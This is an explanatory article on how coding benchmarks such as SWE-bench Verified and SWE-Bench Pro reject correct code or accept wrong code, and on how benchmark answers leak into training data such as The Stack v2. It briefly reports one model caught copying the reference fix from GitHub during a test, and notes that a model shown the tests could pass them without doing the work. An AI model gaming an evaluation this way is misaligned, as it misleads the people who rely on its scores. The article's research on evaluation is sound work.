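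## How often do human-written tests fail correct code?

Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's reviewers found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro to be broken in some way. The tests in a flawed task don't reject every correct answer, so the share of correct answers that fail is lower, probably around one in ten for the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

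### Why correct code fails

When developers add tests to a pull request, they know the names of the new functions and the wording of the error messages, and they often write these details into the tests. This does no harm inside the project, where the tests only have to fit one version of the code. But a model that sees only the issue has to come up with the same details to pass.

The task pylint-4551 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. One of its programs, pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For this class, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`:

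```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The developers put part of their solution in a new function named `get_annotation`, and the updated test file imports it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention this name. Suppose a model does the same work in a function called `read_type_hint`. The diagram is right, but the import fails, and Python stops before running any test in the file. The model therefore also fails any tests there that are unrelated to type hints. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many valid solutions fail this way. When Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench, they used a filter for missing names to remove such tasks, but it did not catch this one.

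In sympy-18199, the tests cover more work than the task describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The issue gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Both 17 × 17 and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0, so the result should include 0.

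A model can fix this by adding a check for the missing case. But the developers' pull request also resolved two other issues, and it extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, while the model receives the description of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Tests can also require one particular result where several would be reasonable. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give the example of django-16667, in which a date field crashed if somebody submitted a very large year. The tests require the field to return exactly `0-0-0`, which the issue doesn't mention. For other invalid dates, the field already returned whatever the user had submitted, so a developer who followed that pattern would fix the crash but still fail the tests.

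Evaluators have to hide the tests, or a model could write code that passes them and does nothing else. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes between hiding test inputs, which is fair, and hiding requirements, which isn't. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, evaluators can fairly test it on a JSON file the model has never seen, but not on a format the task didn't mention, such as YAML.

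### How OpenAI chose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified

Researchers noticed the problem within about a year of SWE-bench's release. The team behind Agentless, a system for resolving issues, inspected the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset. According to Wu and colleagues, the team found that 10% of them lacked information needed for a solution, such as a required name or exact text.

OpenAI organised a much larger review in 2024, in which 93 Python developers rated 1,699 random tasks from SWE-bench, with three developers for each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any one of its three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale.

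In scikit-learn-14520, for instance, a user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether this was intended. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out. Their test passes only if the code gives a two-sentence warning in the exact wording they chose while discussing the pull request. A model can't see that discussion, and the issue contains no request for a warning.

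The reviewers flagged 61.1% of tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. Including other problems, OpenAI excluded 68.3%.

These figures probably overstate how many tasks were unfair, because a single reviewer could exclude a task. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others. The share of sound tasks that at least one of the three flags is then

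$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

OpenAI accepted this because it wanted to be confident in the remaining tasks. Aggarwal and Hu made a much stricter count from the same ratings, including only excluded tasks for which all three reviewers considered the tests unfair, found the description clear and reported no other major problem. There were 112, or 6.6% of the 1,699 tasks.

OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks that passed, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

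### Which flaws remained?

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

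| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require an unstated implementation detail | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests require functions that the task doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a strong model had trouble with them, and such a selection will contain unusually many faulty tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500.

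The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution that a model is likely to write, but they may still reject other correct ones.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of these flaws and partly because its probes of several models suggested that the models had already seen some of the answers. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

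### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes with a written list of requirements and a description of any new interface (the names and inputs that other code will use), which are meant to prevent unfair failures. A model working on pylint-4551 in this format might have received the name `get_annotation`. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript.

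OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of all 731. An automatic filter read the tasks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731).
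- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They studied the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

Most of the problems fell into four categories. Overly strict tests require a specific implementation, as in pylint-4551. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer, as in sympy-18199. Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests instead let incomplete code pass.

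OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. It says this happened because people write issues and pull requests for one another, and contributors and maintainers often discuss them at length. A contributor who picked the wrong function name would find out during that discussion and change it.

### How can a model score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

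Over eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%.

One reason is that "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The agents identified low-coverage tests as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Excluding these tasks lowers the agents' count of broken tasks from 200 to about 170, and the engineers' count from 249 to about 180. A model that failed all the remaining broken tasks and solved everything else would score 75% to 77%.

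That is still less than 80.3%, so the best model must have passed some tasks whose tests or descriptions were unfair. This is possible because a strict test accepts any solution that happens to match it. A model may guess the required name, or choose it because it resembles others in the project. It may also reproduce the developers' fix from its training data, or copy it from GitHub during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model was caught copying from GitHub.

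SWE-bench Verified shows the same effect more clearly. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 95%, leaving 25 of the 500 tasks unsolved, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed. OpenAI had described those 82 as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or human. Either its reviewers overestimated the difficulty of many of them, or the model had information that wasn't in the tasks.

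### What happens when the missing details are added?

Dan and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, repaired SWE-Bench Pro. When tests required behaviour that the instructions didn't mention, the team added it to the instructions and left the tests unchanged, or dropped the task if the missing detail would have given the solution away. Tests with unstated requirements were the main problem in 141 of the 731 tasks (19%). The team repaired 119 of these and dropped 22.

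One of the repaired tasks was to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name can't be read, the program should use the name of its folder. Models followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the test accepts only `Sample`, because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. No agent had solved the task before the researchers added a few words about the ending. Afterward, all five systems they tried solved it.

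They gave each edited instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and added it to the benchmark only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a sensible safeguard because someone who already knows the answer can easily overlook a detail missing from the instruction.

In all, Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 tasks. More than half of them, 247, had faults in the grading software or its environment rather than unfair tests. One task required every model to update a settings file that the hidden tests also changed. The grading software then couldn't install the tests, so correct code failed before any test had run. Many of the other changes in this group only limited which tests the software ran.

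The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solves all but four of the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks (99.4%). Some of the improvement may come from dropping 89 tasks and from instructions that now give more help. Still, the result suggests that most of the leading models' remaining failures on the old version were due to flaws in the benchmark.

### How much do strict tests lower the scores?

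Aggarwal and Hu used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for unfair tests in both benchmarks. They gave each model the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already reviewed, this method found 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those without. Most of these tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

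It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that the failed code was correct, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests. They checked that the loosened tests still failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution. When they reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% passed.

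Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was fair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu also had tests loosened in tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly checked. Some of the patches in the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason.

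The experiment allows a rough estimate of how many correct answers the original tests reject. From the pass rates above, an average submission among the top 30 solved about 373 tasks. If every patch that passed the loosened tests is correct, the median submission gains another 45. The original tests then rejected

$$\frac{45}{373 + 45} \approx 11\%$$

of its correct answers. The real figure is lower if some of the 45 are wrong, and higher if tests in unflagged tasks also reject correct code.

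If all the newly passing patches counted, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to 10 places. As with the stricter tests, much of this movement is probably due to how close their scores are.

### Can a good programmer infer the missing details?

Auditors can be too quick to call a test unfair. No issue lists everything a fix must do, and part of a programmer's job is to work out the rest from the existing code. If a calendar project already has functions called `is_weekend` and `is_holiday`, a developer who adds one for leap years has good reason to call it `is_leap` rather than `leap_year`. A test that expects `is_leap` usefully checks whether the model followed the project's conventions.

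*TestJack* (2026), a study of faults in coding benchmarks, notes that people who write tasks routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer. This does no harm if writer and reader share a background. The study adds that agents may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway, because their instructions often tell them to change as little as possible. Such a failure is the fault of the agent or of whoever wrote its instructions.

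OpenAI took this objection into account in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. It gave its investigating agents access to the repositories because nearby code can often settle an unclear point, and counted a prompt as underspecified only if the missing requirement was "not reasonably inferable". The two models in Aggarwal and Hu's study couldn't see the repositories, so some of the tasks they flagged may be fair. In the final check of the method, the models wrongly flagged four tasks. The tests for each one required a detail that the issue left open, such as a particular order or error message, but nearly every leading submission had chosen that detail.

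The objection doesn't hold for the worst cases. Nobody could infer from the report of a missing root in SymPy that two other issues also needed fixing, or predict the exact wording of scikit-learn's warning. In django-16667, the existing code even leads to a solution that fails the tests. The objection is stronger for pylint-4551, because the project already had a `get_visibility` function, which makes `get_annotation` a natural name. But a programmer could still have solved the problem without adding a function.

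### Combining false accepts and false rejects

False accepts raise a model's score and false rejects lower it. Let s be the share of tasks that the model really solves. Let a be the false accept rate, the share of wrong answers that pass, and b the false reject rate, the share of correct answers that fail. The measured score is

$$m = s(1-b) + (1-s)a$$

The first term counts correct answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass. Suppose s = 0.6, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The score is then 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, close to the true 0.6. But 14% of the verdicts are mistaken, because 6% of all answers are correct but fail the tests, and 8% are wrong but pass.

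Studies of weak tests usually report the share of passing patches that are wrong, rather than the rate a. In this example, that share is 0.08/0.62, or about 13%. It has to be converted before it can go into the formula.

With these error rates, a score is exactly right only if the model solves two thirds of the tasks. Weaker models score too high, and stronger ones too low. A model that really solves 95% would score

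$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.865$$

As models improve, false rejects matter more and false accepts matter less. At a 10% false reject rate, a perfect model would score only 90%. A model that scores 95% must therefore have a lower false reject rate, which means its correct answers match the tests' unstated details unusually often.

Anyone who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

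$$s = \frac{m - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Test errors also make models look more alike, because the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by the denominator. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the denominator is 0.7, so two models that really solve 60% and 70% of the tasks score 62% and 69%, a gap of 7 points instead of 10.

The correction works only with each model's own error rates, which can differ considerably. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, 2026) reports that stricter tests reject between 10.8% and 23.2% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, depending on the agent. The ten best agents are within 3.6 points of one another.

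## How does benchmark code get into training data?

A benchmark's scores can be unreliable if its tests contain errors or if the model has already seen the answers. Benchmarks and training sets take code from the same public repositories, so models will often have seen the answers unless someone prevents it. The makers of the leading models rarely disclose their training data, but The Stack v2, the public dataset used to train StarCoder2, shows how such code is collected. BigCode, an open research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, released the dataset in 2024.

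### One method's path into The Stack v2

Suppose the shop project is on GitHub, with the corrected `discount` method in `Basket.java` and its test `tenPercentOff` in `BasketTest.java`. According to Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, files like these went through the following steps:

1. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, regularly copies public source code. BigCode took the archive's data as of 6 September 2023 and extracted the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch.
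2. BigCode kept files with a permissive licence or no licence at all. It dropped commercial code and code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same licence.
3. Filters removed files that looked like data or machine-generated code, such as those with more than 100,000 lines. No filter singled out tests.
4. BigCode grouped near-identical files and kept one from each group.
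5. It removed personal details, malware, files containing text from certain benchmarks, and 1,561 repositories whose owners had opted out.
6. Java was so common that BigCode used only part of it. The deduplicated dataset has 154 million Java files, of which 62 million went into the training data of the largest StarCoder2 model.

Both shop files would pass the first three steps if the project had a permissive licence. If they also passed the last step, the largest StarCoder2 model would have trained on them four or five times, because its training made about 4.5 passes over the data.

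The search for near-identical files needs a measure of similarity. BigCode breaks each file into runs of five consecutive tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs in two files, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two files together. Suppose the versions of `Basket.java` before and after the fix have 100 runs each and share 90. Their similarity is 90/110, or about 0.82. BigCode's threshold is 0.7, so it would treat them as duplicates if both turned up in different repositories. It prefers the file from the repository with more stars and forks, and then the more recent one. This usually means the original project's version, which contains the fix.

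### What the removal of benchmarks can catch

BigCode searched for text from five benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP, APPS, GSM8K and DS1000. It ignored spaces and line breaks, so it would find a HumanEval solution pasted into a project with different indentation, but it could miss a solution with one renamed variable. BigCode also didn't search the documentation it had gathered from websites, or a group of small maths and coding datasets that it added on purpose.

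None of the five benchmarks was mined from public repositories, so this step can't remove a fix that SWE-bench uses as a reference solution. SWE-bench appeared after BigCode had collected the code, but Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, had been available since 2014. Removing the solutions of such benchmarks would mean deleting current files from widely used libraries, and coding models need those libraries in their training data.

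### Other routes

The main branch of the original repository is only one source of benchmark material:

- Forks and copies preserve code after the original project has changed or disappeared. If a copy has changed enough, it no longer counts as a duplicate.
- Released packages spread a library's code to other projects, because some developers store a copy of the library in their own repository. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, points out that excluding a benchmark's repositories by name misses these copies.
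- Release notes often describe a fix in a sentence or two. BigCode kept nearly all files in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and links, so a `CHANGELOG.md` would usually stay in. Its filters would drop the same notes in a file named `CHANGELOG.txt`.
- Issue discussions contain the task description and sometimes the solution. SWE-bench withholds comments posted after the developer's first commit, but BigCode collected whole discussions.
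- Pull requests hold the description, the fix and the new tests in one place. BigCode included 3.3 million of them. If a repository had more than 1,000 left after filtering, it kept only 100, so most of the pull requests from large projects are missing.
- Re-uploads put a whole benchmark into the training data at once. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched the training data of the first StarCoder model for QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one-line bugs. They found all 40, with about two copies of each.

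### What exactly has the model seen?

A benchmark's repository can be in the training data without the answers. How much the model gains depends on what it has seen and on the task:

| Seen in training | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Other parts of the repository | The project's naming habits and style, but not the answer |
| The method | The answer, if the task is to write the method. In a refactoring task the prompt contains the method anyway |
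| The test | The answer, if the task is to write tests. In other tasks, the names and values that a solution must match |
| The task description | Little by itself, though comments below an issue may explain the fix |
| The solution | The answer, if the task is to resolve the issue |

Training on the test can help a model even if it has never seen the solution. For example, a model trained on the updated test file for pylint-4551 may have learned that its function must be named `get_annotation`.

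### Why a recent snapshot contains old fixes

A model trained on code collected in 2025 may have seen a fix from 2018. A snapshot contains every line that nobody has since removed, however old, so it still includes the fix unless developers have rewritten that part of the program.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, distinguish four ways in which the life of a fix can relate to the collection of training data. Suppose a company copies the shop repository several times between January and June 2025, and states a training cut-off of 31 August. Outsiders know only the cut-off, so they look for each fix in the repository as it stood on that day:

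| Fix | Merged | Removed | In the training data? | In the 31 August version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages in `discount` | 2022 | Never | Yes | Yes |
| The lost penny | July 2025 | Never | No | Yes |
| Price format in `Money.format` | 2023 | April 2025 | Yes | No |
| Emptying the basket in `clear` | 2021 | 2024 | No | No |

The outsiders are right about `discount` and `clear`. They wrongly conclude that the model has seen the fix for the lost penny, which arrived before the cut-off but after the company made its last copy. Wu, He and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, since companies want recent code and so have reason to collect it until shortly before the cut-off. The outsiders also miss the fix to `Money.format`, which developers removed after the company had begun copying.

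Some files in a snapshot dataset are out of date. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025), cited by Chopra, found that the original projects had replaced 17% of The Stack v2's files with newer versions. About one in six of those newer versions is a bug fix, so roughly 3% of the dataset's files lack a fix that their project has made.

Many newer training sets contain a project's history as well as its latest code, so models are more likely to have seen benchmark code. Chopra looked for 2,229 SWE-bench fixes in the histories of their projects. He counted a later version of a file as containing the fix if it had at least 90% of the substantive lines that the fix added. The median fix appeared in 18 later versions on the main branch, and in 24 when he included other branches. Deleting only the file that exactly matches the reference solution does not remove these later versions.

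Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, because one version from each group remains. If that version is the newest, it will usually contain the fix. Chopra inferred this from how the software works and did not trace individual fixes through it. He recommends searching every version on every branch for benchmark solutions.

A repository's history can also contain more information than a snapshot. A snapshot includes the corrected `discount` method but no sign that it was ever wrong. CommitPack, a dataset built from 57.7 million commits, pairs the contents of a file before and after each change. A model trained on such a pair for `Basket.java` is given the bug together with its correction, in a form similar to the benchmark task.

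### How many fixes are in The Stack v2?

Wu, He and colleagues checked six benchmarks of bug fixes against The Stack v2 and found most of the answers there:

| Benchmark | Language | Fixes | Repositories in The Stack v2 | Fixes in The Stack v2 | Fixes in old copies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 500 | 100% | 78.9% | 3.2% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 500 | 100% | 67.0% | 3.3% |
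| BugSwarm | Python | 170 | 85.2% | 77.0% | 3.5% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | Java | 128 | 100% | 62.4% | 10.8% |
| Defects4J | Java | 835 | 100% | 71.8% | 10.2% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 1,839 | 97.8% | 78.0% | 11.6% |

The last column counts fixes that were no longer in the project itself at the cut-off but still appeared elsewhere in the dataset. Wu, He and colleagues attribute these to forks and other copies of old versions, which are more common in Java.

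The share of repositories that appear in training data is much higher for bug-fix benchmarks than the 53% that Cordeiro and colleagues found for Methods2Test by matching names. Bug-fix benchmarks mostly use well-known projects, while Methods2Test includes thousands of obscure ones.

A fix can be in The Stack v2 without being in StarCoder2's training data. Lozhkov and colleagues count 784 million files across 32 popular languages after deduplication, and the largest StarCoder2 model trained on 528 million of them. The table therefore shows how many answers a large public dataset contains, but a given model may have trained on fewer or more of them.

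Zhou and colleagues got a much more reassuring result a year earlier, when they compared 83 software benchmarks with StarCoder's training data. Software made 1.7 trillion comparisons and flagged about 6,700 possible duplicates, of which annotators confirmed 1,950. On average, 4.8% of the tasks in a Python benchmark had a duplicate in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

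A few benchmarks account for much of even these low averages. QuixBugs, at 100%, contributes 2.8 of the 4.8 percentage points in the Python average. The other 35 Python benchmarks average about 2%. Many of those had no duplicates, and most are not collections of bug fixes from public projects.

The two studies also report different figures for the same benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhou and colleagues found duplicates of 10.6% of the tasks, while Wu, He and colleagues found 78.9% of the fixes. For BugsInPy, the figures are 11.0% and 67.0%.

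Most of the gap probably comes from what each study searched for. Zhou and colleagues compared each benchmark task as a whole with each training file, using Jaccard similarity with runs of two tokens and a threshold of 0.7. This works well for a short program copied into a file of its own, but badly for a small fix inside a large file. If a fix has 30 different runs and the file containing it has 3,000, their similarity is 30/3,000, or 0.01, even though the file contains the whole fix. Wu, He and colleagues looked for the fix itself in the project's code.

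The training data differed too. StarCoder used the first version of The Stack, with code collected between 2015 and 2022. Zhou and colleagues searched 12 million Python files, while the deduplicated part of The Stack v2 has 57 million. They searched only the ordinary code files, although StarCoder also trained on commits.

For benchmarks mined from public repositories, the higher figures better indicate whether the answer was available. The lower figures are closer to a minimum because they count only tasks that appear nearly whole in a single file.

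### New repositories with old code

Using only repositories created after a model's stated training cut-off may not exclude code the model has already seen. Wu, He and colleagues tested this precaution on RepoBench, a benchmark in which a model completes a line of code that depends on another file. They used 580 repositories created between October and December 2023, almost entirely after the stated cut-offs of the three models they examined. Their detection method, which checks whether a model can supply rare words from a repository, found signs of memorisation in about 15% of the repositories.

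That figure is slightly too high. The paper's own counts are 78 of 580 repositories for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o, which is 12% to 14%. The paper flags a repository when its result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, so up to 29 repositories per model could be false alarms, leaving at least 39 for each.

New repositories were probably flagged because people fill them with old code. One of the repositories flagged for all three models combines several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar contents had been on GitHub since 2018. A repository's creation date is therefore weak evidence that its code is new, and evaluators need to check when each method and test first appeared in public.

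### Does it help that methods and tests are in separate files?

Contamination arguably matters little when the task is to write tests. If the method `discount` is in `Basket.java` and its test, `tenPercentOff`, is in `BasketTest.java`, a model may have trained on both without learning that one tests the other.

The way models are trained gives this argument some support. A model processes a limited stretch of text at a time, called its context window. For the first StarCoder, BigCode filled each window with files from random repositories, so a method and its test rarely appeared together. For StarCoder2, BigCode grouped files by repository but put each repository's files in random order. In a repository with n files, the chance that two particular files are adjacent is 2/n, or 1% for 200 files. Most of StarCoder2's training used windows of about 4,000 tokens, which hold only a few files.

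A model may reproduce a memorised test even if it never processed the test file together with the class being tested. `BasketTest.java` contains the name of the class, calls to its methods and the expected results. If a model has memorised that file, a request for tests of `Basket` may be enough to make it output `assertEquals(180, basket.total())`.

Some training data also keeps code and its tests together. A pull request that fixes `discount` and adds the test `tenPercentOff` contains both in one document. Methods2Test stores each test beside the method it tests, and CAT-LM was deliberately trained on code files paired with their test files.

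Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, tried to separate the effect of seeing a test from the effect of seeing the function it checks. They took all their Python functions from The Stack v2 and divided them by whether they could find tests for them in the same dataset. On average, the 12 models they evaluated wrote better tests for the functions whose tests were public. This counts against the argument, though not decisively, because functions that developers have tested may also be easier to test.

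Public tests don't always help a model, however. *DISTINCT* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-V3 was given buggy methods from Defects4J and QuixBugs and asked to write tests. Both collections had been public for years, yet none of the model's tests revealed a bug. The Defects4J result is weak evidence because only 22% of the tests compiled, but for QuixBugs 75% did. Xue and colleagues blame the prompt, which included the faulty code but no description of what the code was supposed to do.

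## How can one tell whether a model has seen the benchmark?

The method depends on what a model's makers share. If they publish the training data, researchers can search it for the benchmark. If they publish the model itself, researchers can check the probability it assigns to each token of a solution. The makers of most leading models share neither, so outsiders can only send prompts and study the replies.

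### Searching the training data

The quickest search is for the repository's name, but it misses renamed projects. A search for the exact text of a fix doesn't depend on the project's name, but it fails if anyone has changed the copy. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, use the standard classification of code clones (copies and near-copies) to describe such changes. Here it is applied to `is_leap`:

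| Type of clone | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | Someone adds a comment above the `return` line |
| 2 | Also names and fixed values | `year` becomes `y` |
| 3 | Also some of the statements | Someone adds a line that prints the year |
| 4 | All of the code, but not the result | `calendar.monthrange(year, 2)[1] == 29` |

A search that ignores spacing and comments finds type 1 clones. A search for near-duplicates also finds many type 3 clones, because a long file with a few new lines still shares most of its text with the original. But it can miss a copy in which only one name has changed. If each name, number and symbol counts as a token, `is_leap` has 22 runs of five tokens, and changing `year` to `y` alters 18 of them. The two versions share 4 of 40 distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.1, far below BigCode's threshold of 0.7.

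Searchers can get around this by replacing every name with the same placeholder before comparing, though this also makes unrelated functions look more alike. No text search will find type 4 code, which may not be a copy, since a programmer could have written it independently.

Short matches can also mislead. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined GitHub files held out of a training set. On average, 76.9% of the seven-word runs in these files also appeared somewhere in the training set. Fragments of a benchmark solution will therefore turn up in almost any large collection of code, so a search needs to find most of the solution in one place.

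### Using the model's probabilities

When the training data is secret but the model is open, researchers can measure how well the model predicts a piece of code. The usual measure is the loss. For a text x of N tokens, it is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text, or just that the text is easy to predict. In a Python loop, for example, `for` and a variable name are nearly always followed by `in`, so a correct prediction of `in` is no sign of memory. Three other tests try to allow for this:

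- The compression-ratio test divides the loss by the size of the text after compression. Repetitive code compresses well, so a low loss on it counts for less.
- Min-K% averages only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains a few tokens the model did not expect.
- The reference-model test subtracts the loss of another model on the same text. If both models predict the text well, it is probably just easy.

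Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to each of the ten tokens in one snippet. In another ten-token snippet, it assigns 0.9 to nine tokens and 0.001 to the other. The average losses are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.79. With K set to 10, Min-K% uses only the least likely token in each snippet, so the scores are 0.78 and 6.9, and it would rate the second snippet as much less likely to be in the training data.

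Researchers usually report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen seen example above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Duan and colleagues tried five tests on models with public training data. None exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code, where the results ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. In *Membership Inference Risks in Quantized Models* (2025), most tests did no better than guessing. The only competitive tests compared the model with a pool of reference models, which takes a lot of computation.

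It is even harder to tell whether a model has seen a bug fix. Wu, He and colleagues ran the four tests above on six bug-fixing benchmarks, and the AUC was typically around 0.5. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the fix only replaces the value `1` with the variable `right`. The tests gave the code nearly the same score before and after the change, so they couldn't show which version the model had seen.

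Duan and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the fact that large models process an enormous amount of text, most of it about once, so a single document leaves little trace. The tests worked better on models trained on the same data many times. When the researchers altered a few tokens in a text from the training data, the tests classed it as unseen, often with more confidence than they classed text that really was unseen. Li, Wei and colleagues found that changes of types 1 to 3 made such tests less reliable on code.

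The tests can also look more accurate than they are if the unseen examples are newer than the seen ones, because the tests may then be detecting the age of the text. This may have inflated one of the better results. When Wu, He and colleagues asked only whether a whole repository was in the training data, the reference-model test reached an AUC of 0.96 for StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, but nearly all the unseen repositories were created after the training data was collected.

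### BenchChecker

BenchChecker, which Wu, He and colleagues built, uses the model's text output, the project's public history and the training cut-off, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. It first tests whether the model trained on the repository, then checks whether the fix was still in the repository at the cut-off.

In the first stage, BenchChecker takes snippets from the repository and cuts each one off just before a chosen word. It then asks the model to continue each snippet several times and counts a hit if any reply supplies the word. In the shop project, `price` would be a useless choice because any model might guess it. But if several files contain `Till.open(farthingMode)`, a model that supplies `farthingMode` has probably seen the project, since the name is rare elsewhere and `Till.open(` doesn't suggest it.

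BenchChecker looks for words that are repeated in the project, rare in other projects and hard to guess from the preceding code. It checks rarity in a large collection of public code, and uses a small language model to judge how guessable each word is, because small models memorise less. With all three rules, it correctly classified every repository in a test on StarCoder with SWE-bench Verified. The researchers then dropped one rule at a time:

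| Rule dropped | Effect |
|---|---|
| Repeated in the project | It found only 43% of the repositories in the training data |
| Rare in other projects | It wrongly flagged 49% of the other repositories |
| Hard to guess from context | It wrongly flagged 32% of the other repositories |

Some hits will still be luck, so the tool uses a binomial test to find out whether there are too many for luck to explain. If the model gets k hits in n queries, and the chance of a lucky hit is P₀, the probability of at least k lucky hits is

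$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^i(1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

If a model answers 20 queries, each with a 10% chance of a lucky hit, luck alone would produce two hits on average. The probability of getting six or more by luck is about 0.011, so six hits are unlikely to be luck. The real tool also gives more weight to words that are rarer and harder to guess.

The answer depends heavily on P₀. Wu, He and colleagues found the best value to be about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more regular. At 0.2, the same 6 hits give a p-value of about 0.20, which is too high to count as evidence.

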